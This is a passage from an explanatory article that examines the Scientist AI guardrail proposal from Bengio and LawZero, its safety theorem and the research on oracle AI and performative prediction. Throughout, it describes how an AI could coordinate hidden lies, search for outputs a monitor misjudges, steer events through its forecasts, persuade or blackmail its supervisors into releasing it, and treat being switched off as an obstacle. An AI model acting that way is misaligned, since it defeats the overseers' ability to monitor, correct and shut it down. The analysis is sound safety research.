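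| Chance of harm without an answer | Chance of harm with the answer | Rise in log-odds | Result at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 | Withhold |
| 20% | 25% | 0.29 | Release |
| 20% | 40% | 0.98 | Release |

When harm is rare, the change in log-odds depends on how many times the risk multiplies, not on how many percentage points it rises. This suits the disasters Bengio has in mind, which should be very unlikely to begin with. But the guardrail would release an answer that raised a patient's risk of bleeding from 20 to 40 per cent, so a medical version would need a much lower threshold.

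Small risks can also accumulate. Five answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass, but if their effects added up, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. They also assume that silence is the cautious choice, which may not hold when a doctor needs to know how to treat a bleeding patient.

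The guardrail does choose outputs for their consequences. The authors accept this because people write its criteria in code that others can inspect, and its decisions never feed back into the Predictor's training. They would build agents the same way, with the goals in the scaffold. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would let users ask only factual questions and have the system refuse to predict what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

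All this depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm. The paper's safety theorem concerns whether training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm.

### How much of it exists?

LawZero has not published results from a trained Predictor. The July 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The only experimental paper on LawZero's research list tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It found that these models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, which matters for AI safety but does not test Scientist AI.

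In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. According to LawZero (2026), the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a November 2026 article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Their first job would be to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

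Building the Predictor could be expensive because it has to be trained from random weights. Starting from an existing language model wouldn't work, since that model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could match a language model's abilities with the same data and computing power, since contextualization adds information and removes none. For example, "the next word in this passage is 'bleed'" is a true-or-false statement, so a good Predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's predictions. They have not tested this. But a Predictor that can do this could also imitate people on request, and only the scaffold would stop it.

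A cheaper experiment, which the paper mentions as a possible source of evidence, would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data. This would not produce a true Scientist AI, but it could show whether contextualization makes answers more accurate.

### Fields where people mostly assert things

The Predictor's training data would include plenty of facts about mathematics and much of natural science, but nearly all its data about history, politics or business would be people's assertions. A system trained on few facts about politics might never learn what a factual question about politics means, and might answer with what people usually say.

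Bengio and colleagues reply that the network would get practice in every field. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. They expect facts to be better explanations because one fact can account for many claims. If a compound is toxic, that explains reports from laboratories in ten countries, while a theory made up only of claims must explain each report separately. They also expect the meaning of factual statements to carry over from fields with measurements to fields without them, because new sentences combine familiar parts.

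However, "informed people believe X" can also explain the reports, often more directly, since people usually write what they believe. Measurements can separate the two explanations, as when researchers found that a bacterium causes many of the stomach ulcers doctors had long blamed on stress. Without measurements, the data may fit both explanations equally well. The authors answer that a network would need extra complexity to give factual statements one meaning in medicine and another in history, and that training favours simplicity. This is plausible, but they class it as a premise to test. They propose pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for the fact or for what someone claimed, along with checks that answers stay the same across languages and do not contradict one another. A harder test would use only texts from before experts changed their minds, and check whether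 the Predictor was less confident than the experts had been.

Even a perfect factual mode is limited by the available evidence. If a hundred historians only repeat a claim from one medieval chronicle, they add no evidence for it. The correct probability that the claim is true might then be close to 50 per cent, which is of little help to someone who has to make a decision.

The system would be even less able to judge moral claims. It would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing. Their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false. The people who set up a guardrail must therefore themselves describe the harms.

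### How close is close enough?

The formal results on accuracy hold only with enough data and computation. In one of them, Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare as training continues. A confident mistake here means that the Predictor gives a probability above 95 per cent when the true posterior is below 90 per cent, or makes the equivalent mistake near zero. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, and the result follows from that assumption in a few lines. The hard part is to show that a real network gets close to the posterior with realistic amounts of data and computation.

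The proposed safeguard for an imperfect Predictor is to leave a margin for error and to abstain when uncertainty is large. If the Predictor's estimates were never off by more than 3 percentage points and the limit on risk was 10 per cent, the system could stay within the limit by acting only when the estimated risk was below 7 per cent. But developers need to know how large the errors are to choose the margin, and they cannot compute the posterior to compare it with the estimates. They can test the Predictor on questions with known answers, but most of those come from fields with plenty of measurements.

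## What does the safety argument for Scientist AI prove?

A perfectly trained Predictor would return the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate given the prior and the data. Real training is imperfect and might produce a Predictor that wrongly rates harmful outputs as safe. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove in a few lines that the probability of ending up with such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers, but nobody has proved that these numbers are small.

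### What counts as dangerous

The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system persuading its operators to turn off their monitoring. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing every answer the guardrail allows, rather than always staying silent, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a limit the designers have set. The guardrail makes a similar comparison for one answer at a time, but this definition covers everything the system releases.

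Both probabilities come from the posterior rather than from what would really happen, so a Predictor could cause a disaster without counting as dangerous if nothing in the data points to the hazard. The argument also works only if the perfect Predictor is safe. If many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk even with perfect estimates, the Predictors closest to perfection would probably be dangerous too. For each harmful event and each way of using the system, the designers have to check or assume that the risk doesn't add up in this way.

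### The bound

The loss is a number that measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior, with zero for a perfect match. A loss band is a group of Predictors whose losses fall in the same narrow range. Developers begin training with random weights, and the initialization distribution describes how likely each possible Predictor is at that point. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under the initialization distribution.
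- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose training ends in band A 70 per cent of the time and in band B 30 per cent of the time. Under the initialization distribution, one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in band A and one in ten billion in band B. Training multiplies the dangerous share by 1,000 in band A and by 200 in band B. The overall probability is

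0.7 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × (2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷.

This is a weighted average of the two bands, so it cannot exceed the largest share times the largest increase, which is one in a million. If C_bad were 100 million instead of 1,000, the limit would be one in ten. If C_bad were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The theorem concerns how rare dangerous Predictors are among those with similar losses, meaning those that predict about equally well. This restriction is essential because rarity among random networks does not protect against something that training favours. A random network could not translate a sentence, for example, but training reliably produces networks that can. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio left out this restriction when he described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could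 not do except by incredible luck.

This makes R_shell hard to measure. Almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers could draw random networks for years without finding one in the loss bands that matter.

### Ten thousand errors or one

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many wrong answers that all help the same plan. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

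The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

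Bengio and colleagues present this as a rough illustration and note that their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that friendly replies are safe, and so approves all 10,000. The other 999 make each error independently, about 0.9 per cent of the time. Any given error still occurs in 1 per cent of Predictors, but one Predictor in 1,000 now makes every error.

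Neural networks are likely to have such shared errors because they apply what they learn from one question to similar ones. Bengio and colleagues rely on this ability when they argue that the Predictor will understand statements it has never seen, but it also spreads mistakes. For example, a Predictor that took "severe harm" to mean harm that somebody reports would underestimate the danger to every user whose harm goes unreported. Bengio and colleagues reply that a mistake about meaning is dangerous only if it consistently favours the harmful event, and that such a mistake would usually conflict with paraphrases and other related statements. These conflicts should expose crude misreadings, but a single subtle misreading of the phrase that defines the harm would affect every safety check.

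The guardrail's rule allows an even simpler shared error, because it considers only how much releasing an output raises the estimated risk of harm. If a Predictor gave the same estimate whether or not the system released an output, every output would pass. An untrained network that gives an estimate of about 50 per cent for everything would do this. If the guardrail instead blocked any output with an estimated risk above, say, 1 per cent, a dangerous Predictor would have to give low estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues expect an untrained starting point to help for this reason, but the reason doesn't apply to a guardrail that considers only the rise in risk.

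If the chatbot would do severe harm when unchecked, most untrained Predictors would be dangerous as its guardrail. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, including the bands where untrained networks lie, so it would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The designers could fix this by adding an absolute limit on risk. They could also use a version of the bound in the paper's appendix, which treats each band separately and gives little weight to bands that training has already moved past.

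Even if the Predictor's errors have no common cause, a chatbot that is trying to get harmful replies approved could search for ones that the Predictor misjudges. With independent errors and an error rate of 1 per cent, it would need about 100 attempts for each success. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of attack. Bengio accepts that a separately trained agent could find loopholes this way, and he told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is hopeless for any imperfect guardrail. He wants to train the agent and the guardrail together in one network so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

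### The geometry behind the argument

The appendix gives a more careful argument for rarity. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector from the posterior in a space with a huge number of dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. Only a few of those dimensions matter for a particular harm. If the vector points in a random direction, almost none of its squared length will lie in those few dimensions.

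As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, and that a Predictor is dangerous only if at least 10 per cent of the arrow's squared length lies in those 100. The average share in those dimensions is 1 per cent. The formula in the appendix shows that the probability of reaching 10 per cent is at most exp(−722), or about 10⁻³¹⁴.

That result depends on every direction being equally likely. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors can stop being rare if they line up with "flat" directions, along which a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. The average Predictor might then have 10 per cent of its error in the harmful dimensions, and the formula would give no protection. A real network also has far fewer weights than there are possible questions, so it cannot vary all its answers separately. Its shared weights produce linked errors,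 which the random arrow leaves out.

### How much does a small C_bad assume?

Bengio and colleagues state the limit on C_bad as a requirement and do not derive it from the training method. They describe the theorem as "algebraic" once that requirement is assumed.

A tiny R_shell doesn't show that training is safe if C_bad is unknown. Suppose training produced a dangerous Predictor one time in ten. The theorem would still hold if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were at least 100 million, or if R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and C_bad were at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁹.

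The main reason to expect a small C_bad is consequence-invariance, the rule that training must not use the effects of the Predictor's answers. Under this rule, training does not reward a Predictor for helping to cause harm. Training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, because it responds to features such as the size of the network's errors and the shape of the loss around its current weights, and some of these might be more common in dangerous Predictors.

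Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call the logarithm of the largest such effect K. They expect K to grow with the number of errors that a harm requires, not with the vastly larger number of possible questions. But if K equalled the 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, training could still multiply the dangerous share by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴³. The risk would remain negligible if R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but not if a single shared error raised R_shell to one in 1,000. The argument for a small C_bad therefore depends on errors being independent, as does the argument for a small R_shell. Adding random noise to training might dilute accidental effects, though Bengio and colleagues say this needs theoretical and experimental study.

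Consequence-invariance removes one strong reason to expect dangerous Predictors, which is an advantage over training that rewards results. But a sceptic's main worry is that training might favour dangerous Predictors for some other reason, and the theorem assumes rather than proves that any such bias is small.

### A goal inside the network

An inner optimizer is a goal-seeking process that a network learns during training. For example, a network that predicts the moves of chess masters might learn to search for winning moves, because masters tend to play them. The search is harmless as long as it only helps predict their moves. But such a process could come to control the network's answers. It could predict accurately almost everywhere and give false answers only where they served its goal, so a single process would produce thousands of coordinated errors.

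Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem counts all dangerous Predictors, regardless of what makes them dangerous. An inner optimizer would have to reveal its goal in the explanations that accompany its answers, or repeatedly give answers to safety questions that differ from the posterior, which raises the loss. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, and its training data are fixed, so training would not reward it for influencing what data people collect later.

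However, the training loss may do little to prevent lying. Suppose safety questions make up 1 per cent of training and the network lies on one in 10,000 of them. Its lies then affect only one training question in a million, and ordinary errors elsewhere could easily hide their effect on the average loss. The network could also coordinate its lies without memory. If it has the same goal each time it runs, it can reach compatible decisions without passing information from one run to the next.

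A related worry is that the posterior might favor explanations in which a hidden schemer shaped the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would make the system more cautious, since a Predictor that favored such an explanation would also predict the schemer's harmful acts. People could also find the schemer by asking for explanations. This is a good answer if the network can put the hypothesis into words. A malicious process hidden in the weights would be a different problem, for which Bengio and colleagues rely on the claim that such Predictors are rare.

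### Knowledge the network does not report

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it has. Suppose a company fakes the results of a drug trial, and a network detects a pattern in the digits that real measurements would not have. When a user asks whether the drug is safe, the network could use this information, or it could answer as a well-informed scientist who had missed the fraud would. If the training data contain only answers that people could check, both ways of answering may score equally well.

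Scientist AI's main defence is contextualization, which lets a user ask whether a drug is safe rather than what a scientist would say about it. People can also question the Predictor about the Explainer's intermediate statements, because these are in ordinary language. In the talk, Bengio said that he was "not actually solving" the problem. He claimed only that, with enough data and computation, the system might withhold something but would not confidently assert a falsehood.

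Bengio replaces uncertain predictions about harm with statements about their probability. We can't be certain today whether "this drug will injure someone" is true, but "the posterior probability of injury is between 90 and 95 per cent" is either true or false. The Predictor can output "true", "false" or "unknown", and the guardrail can block action when the output is "unknown".

This works only if the Predictor reports more uncertainty when its estimate leaves out relevant knowledge. If one drug in 10,000 causes a particular injury, a Predictor that failed to use its information about the fraud might report a risk of 0.01 per cent, and the guardrail would let the drug through unless the Predictor also recognised that its estimate was unreliable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training the system to estimate its own uncertainty, but this has a similar problem, because it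 relies on the network to report its uncertainty accurately as well as its estimates.

Bengio and colleagues admit that the network may contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements. They argue that the theorem does not require this problem to be fully solved, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors. The safety case therefore again depends on such errors being rare.

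### Objections from outside

Several critics responded to Bengio's 2025 plan before he published the theorem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on computational grounds that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent, and that if the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. Bengio answered in the interview that predicting harm is a specialised task that needs less computation than acting. That may be true for ordinary harms, but a guardrail also has to understand any plan the more powerful agent devises.

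The blog post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two other problems. First, training on human writing could again produce a model that plays malicious characters. Contextualization is meant to prevent this but is still untested. Second, a system cannot learn causes from data unless it also acts or starts with causal assumptions. This matters because the guardrail has to predict what releasing an answer would cause. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Scientist AI could also learn from past experiments, but they would help less with a kind of action that nobody has tried.

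*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable and treats the Predictor as a valuable part of a larger system. It recommends adding different and partly independent controls and separate verification. This would especially help with shared errors, because a check that does not rely on the Predictor is less likely to make the same mistake.

### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could still test parts of the argument on small Predictors. The table lists tests that Bengio and colleagues propose and others that follow from the objections.

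| Assumption | Possible test | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at a given loss | Search for them among many Predictors with similar losses | Finding none does not prove that there are none |
| Errors are mostly independent | Count how often two safety errors occur in the same Predictor | A rare shared error may not appear in the sample |
| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors | Check whether the features that training responds to can predict which Predictors are dangerous | Researchers need a safe substitute for real danger |
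| Explanations reveal hidden goals | Plant a goal in a small Predictor and have people look for it | A goal that arises by itself may be harder to find |
| Words keep their ordinary meaning | Compare the Predictor's use of "harm" with an ordinary language model's | Both models may share a misunderstanding |

Testing for shared errors would take fairly little compute. In the chatbot example, two given errors would occur together in one Predictor in 10,000 if they were independent. With the shared belief about friendly replies, they would occur together in about 11 in 10,000, even though each error would be just as common as before. A few tens of thousands of Predictors would be enough to detect the difference, and each could be very small.

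Showing that R_shell is tiny is much harder. If researchers drew 3,000 Predictors at random from a loss band and found none dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the dangerous share was below about one in 1,000. To support a figure of one in a billion, they would have to draw three billion. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate the frequency of very rare states, but they accept that experiments alone could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not prove it.

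The experiments that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours would test other things. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to train a larger existing model further in the new way and see whether it deceives less. Ability has been hard to measure because most open models score lower on standard tests after a little further training on anything. This is probably because their developers fitted them too closely to those tests.

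A retrained model would also lack the guarantee, because the theorem compares the trained Predictor with the Predictors that random weights produce. If the retrained model turned out to be more honest, that would be good evidence for the training method, but it would not show that R_shell or C_bad is small.

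## Can a system that only answers questions still steer events?

Even a perfectly honest Predictor would change the world through its answers, because people act on what they read. Researchers studied this problem long before Scientist AI, while looking for ways to confine a superintelligent system. Such a system could do enormous damage if its goals were flawed, and giving it the right goals had proved harder than expected. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and therefore seemed easier to control. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

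An oracle with goals of its own could use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail the people who run it, or give advice that eventually led to its release. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle persuaded another person, playing its supervisor, to release it surprisingly often.

Bengio hopes to avoid this by building a system that has no goals. But developers can accidentally give a system a goal if they reward it for correctly predicting a future that its own answers affect. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result correctly. The player can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the match.

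### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it is about. A forecast of heavy traffic, for instance, sends drivers onto other roads. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If p is the announced probability of a run, the actual probability in this example is

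f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if announcing it makes it correct, so that f(p) = p. This happens when one of the brackets is zero, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Any other forecast becomes wrong once announced. The same bank on the same day could be fairly safe or close to collapse, depending on which forecast the newspaper prints, and either forecast would be correct.

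A common accuracy score is the squared error, which penalises a forecast by (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f),

where f is the actual probability after the announcement. The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
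|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The penalties at 10 and 90 per cent are equal, so the score does not favour the forecast that probably saves the bank. The 60 per cent forecast is equally accurate, but its penalty is higher because the outcome is harder to predict.

The system gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain. The actual chance after that announcement is only 94.6 per cent, but the panic makes the outcome so predictable that the error adds little to the penalty. Under the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models, the best announcement is about 97 per cent. With either score, a system selected for low penalties would push the bank towards a run and exaggerate the danger.

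The same thing can happen without a panic. Suppose a food guide predicts whether a new restaurant will survive its first year, and each extra percentage point in the forecast attracts enough customers to raise the real chance by 0.2 points. If only a forecast of 80 per cent would match the real chance it produces, announcing 90 per cent would raise that chance to 82 per cent and cut the expected penalty from 0.160 to 0.154. The guide would therefore score better by overstating the chance by 8 points than by forecasting honestly.

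Oesterheld and colleagues examine strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts don't affect events. They prove that every such rule can favour a forecast that is not self-consistent, even when a self-consistent one exists. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was off by an average equivalent to about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

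### Which kinds of training reward steering?

Suppose the newspaper's system forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a run and is right. It may have reported how likely a run was, given that the newspaper would print that figure. Or training may have favoured high forecasts because they caused panics, which made the outcome easier to predict. The forecast and its accuracy don't show which happened, so one has to look at how developers trained the system.

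Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the actual probability is q, and let f(p) be the actual probability once p is announced. Training that maximizes S(p, f(p)) rewards the system for changing f(p), and so for steering events. If training instead holds q fixed while adjusting p, it rewards only moving the forecast closer to q.

| Training arrangement | Does it reward steering? | Reason |
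|---|---|---|
| Fit the system to a fixed archive of past events | No | Its forecasts cannot change those events |
| Publish forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well | Yes | A forecast can score well by making events predictable |
| Publish forecasts from several versions and keep the version with the best record | Yes | Selection has the same effect as a reward |
| Publish forecasts, then refit the system to the outcomes as if it had not affected them | No | Each round holds the outcomes fixed |
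| Score only the forecasts that nobody reads | No | An unread forecast cannot influence anyone |

Repeated refitting can still do harm. If the newspaper's system starts by announcing a 50 per cent chance of a run, runs happen 47.6 per cent of the time, so it next announces 47.6 per cent, then 44.6 per cent, and ends up near 10 per cent. If it starts at 70 per cent, it moves to 71.8, then 73.8, and ends up near 90. In that case the bank probably fails because the forecasts happened to start high, even though nothing in the training rewards a panic.

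Scientist AI's consequence-invariance rule excludes the two arrangements that reward steering. But it allows later training on the outcomes of earlier forecasts, so the system could drift in the same way unless it also learned how its forecasts affect events.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for an oracle that is superintelligent and would escape if it could. The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

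1. The oracle writes its answer, and in most cases the operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. It gets no reward, whatever happens afterwards.
2. In a small, random share of cases, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its prediction, so it would gain nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

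In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a published forecast therefore made 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but the network was not trained to find such self-consistent forecasts.

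The counterfactual oracle therefore gives up some accuracy in the cases people care about. This does little harm where forecasts hardly affect events, as with the weather, but the newspaper's readers would learn only how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed no forecast. The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from the hidden cases, which might be one in 100. The questions must have answers that a machine can check, and the hidden cases must include the events being asked about. For example, a doctor who asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone also gives the treatment in the hidden cases.

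People must also leave the hidden answers unread, even when one might contain an urgent warning. They can't ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. This makes it hard for the oracle to convey a plan or a persuasive argument, but people still read the answer, so it can be self-fulfilling. An oracle asked which share will rise most could pick one that will rise because investors follow its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it.

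Short answers can also be dangerous in combination, even if each is safe separately. An oracle limited to five bits can give 32 different answers, so two such oracles can give 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore judge and reward one oracle's answer before asking the next, which is impractical if the outcome takes years to become clear.

### Changing the score or the question

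Oesterheld and colleagues looked for better scoring rules. For yes-or-no forecasts, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. A network trained this way might predict badly where the reward for accuracy was small. The rules also favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, regardless of which is better for the bank. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

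In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation, but they also cover only yes-or-no forecasts. Chan's model includes audits of the forecaster.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest removing the part of the penalty that measures how unpredictable the event is. This would penalise the newspaper's system only for the gap between its forecast and the actual probability. The penalty would be zero for announcing 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and about 0.003 for announcing a certain run. This removes the reward for causing panic, but it still doesn't favour the forecast that saves the bank. The method also needs at least two comparable outcomes under the same forecast to estimate the actual probability, which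 is feasible for daily traffic but not for one bank in a particular week.

Another option is to ask for a separate forecast under each possible policy, as Boeken and colleagues suggest. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a major Covid-19 wave above 50 per cent. Suppose also that distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. A high forecast then prevents the wave and a low one allows it, so no forecast can be right. If asked about each policy separately, the system can correctly answer that the wave will come without distancing and will not come with it. This works because the forecast affects the wave only through the government's decision, which each question already specifies.

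However, conditional forecasts give a system that is rewarded for accuracy a new way to steer events. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that fits the bank well. Suppose regulators will choose whichever of two rescue plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of saving the bank, and plan B has a 25 per cent chance. With honest forecasts, the regulators choose plan A, and the system's expected penalty for inaccuracy is 0.25. If the system says that plan A has only a 20 per cent chance, they choose plan B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The regulators don't discover the lie because they never try plan A.

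The regulators could instead reward the system for how well the rescue turns out. It would then have no reason to steer them away from the better plan, but it would have a stake in the outcome, which a non-agentic design is meant to avoid.

### Leaving the choice to audited code

Scientist AI treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, meaning an action that can change the future but provides no evidence about the past. A user can ask the Predictor how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 10 per cent, or any other figure. Each question has a single correct answer. The scaffold around the Predictor can then search for figures that the Predictor would still endorse after accounting for the effect of printing them.

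If there are several forecasts, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. In the bank example, the scaffold would print 10 per cent. The scaffold still steers events, but people decide the direction and others can check the code.

That is easy to defend when nearly everyone wants the bank to survive. It is harder when a forecast could tip an election towards either candidate, because whoever writes the criterion could decide who wins. Auditors could see the criterion, but they might not agree on a fair one. Readers would also need to know that a different forecast could have been just as correct.

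The approach depends on the Predictor knowing how people will react to each possible forecast. There are no records of how people respond to a new system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. But people may react differently to a forecast in an artificial situation than they do when their savings are at risk.

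When no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest to being so. In the Covid-19 example this would be 50 per cent, which leads to no distancing and makes a wave certain, so even the best forecast is 50 percentage points off. The scaffold could decline to answer, but silence can influence people too. If a newspaper that prints a forecast every morning left the space blank, depositors might assume the worst.

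### Predicting someone who has goals

A predictor can also steer events by accurately predicting what someone with goals would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this danger by treating language models as predictors of text, which people can use by supplying the beginning of a document and asking for the rest. A researcher might supply the title page of a brilliant paper on AI safety, dated 20 years from now. To continue it well, the model has to predict who would write such a paper. By then the most likely author might be an AI, possibly one trying to mislead its readers. An accurate continuation would then include the misleading parts.

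Asking for more impressive work increases this risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model estimates that deceptive AIs will write 1 per cent of the papers published that year, and that a deceptive AI is 50 times as likely as any other author to produce a paper this impressive. The odds that a deceptive AI wrote it are then 50 to 99, a probability of about one in three. This risk exists even if the model has no goal of its own, so it differs from the danger of a goal-seeking inner optimizer.

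Hubinger and colleagues recommend describing a situation in which the author is probably human, for example by choosing an earlier date or a world in which AI has advanced slowly, and asking only for work that people could plausibly do. These restrictions make the model less useful on tasks where it could exceed human ability. A false date may also lead the model to treat the document as fake.

LawZero cites later evidence from Anthropic suggesting that training AI models on text about undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way. This supports the concern about imitation, but it is a much simpler effect than a predicted AI using a document to carry out a plan.

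Scientist AI relies on contextualization to avoid this kind of imitation. The Predictor must still model agents, because judging whether an AI's plan is dangerous requires predicting what that AI would do next. But if the scaffold releases only a probability, a simulated agent has little room to influence anyone, as with a low-bandwidth oracle. The explanations that accompany the probabilities give it more room, because they are text that may persuade readers.

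## Does solving long, hard problems require wanting something?

Drexler and Bengio both assume that designers can make a system very capable without giving it goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this assumption fails for the problems people most want AI to solve.

### Persistence as a kind of wanting

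Soares defines wanting by behaviour. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they would start talking about its goals if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

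Long real-world projects keep running into problems that nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target after each problem would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its original target. In a hypothetical project with 30 such problems, a system that returns to its target 90 per cent of the time after each one would finish only 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). At 99 per cent, it would finish 74 per cent of the time. Soares uses "wanting" to mean this persistence, so the link between long tasks and wanting is almost a tautology.

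Having an oracle write the whole plan in advance for people to carry out would not avoid the problem. A plan for 20 experiments with two possible results each would need about a million branches (2²⁰), and a surprising result may call for new concepts that no branch contains. People would therefore have to consult the oracle again after every result. Soares thinks that calling the system an oracle would then only reassure people, because its answers would steer the project at every step.

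He adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and friends, and later invented contraception. An AI could similarly end up with aims that merely correlated with success in training. By then it would be good at removing obstacles, and it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

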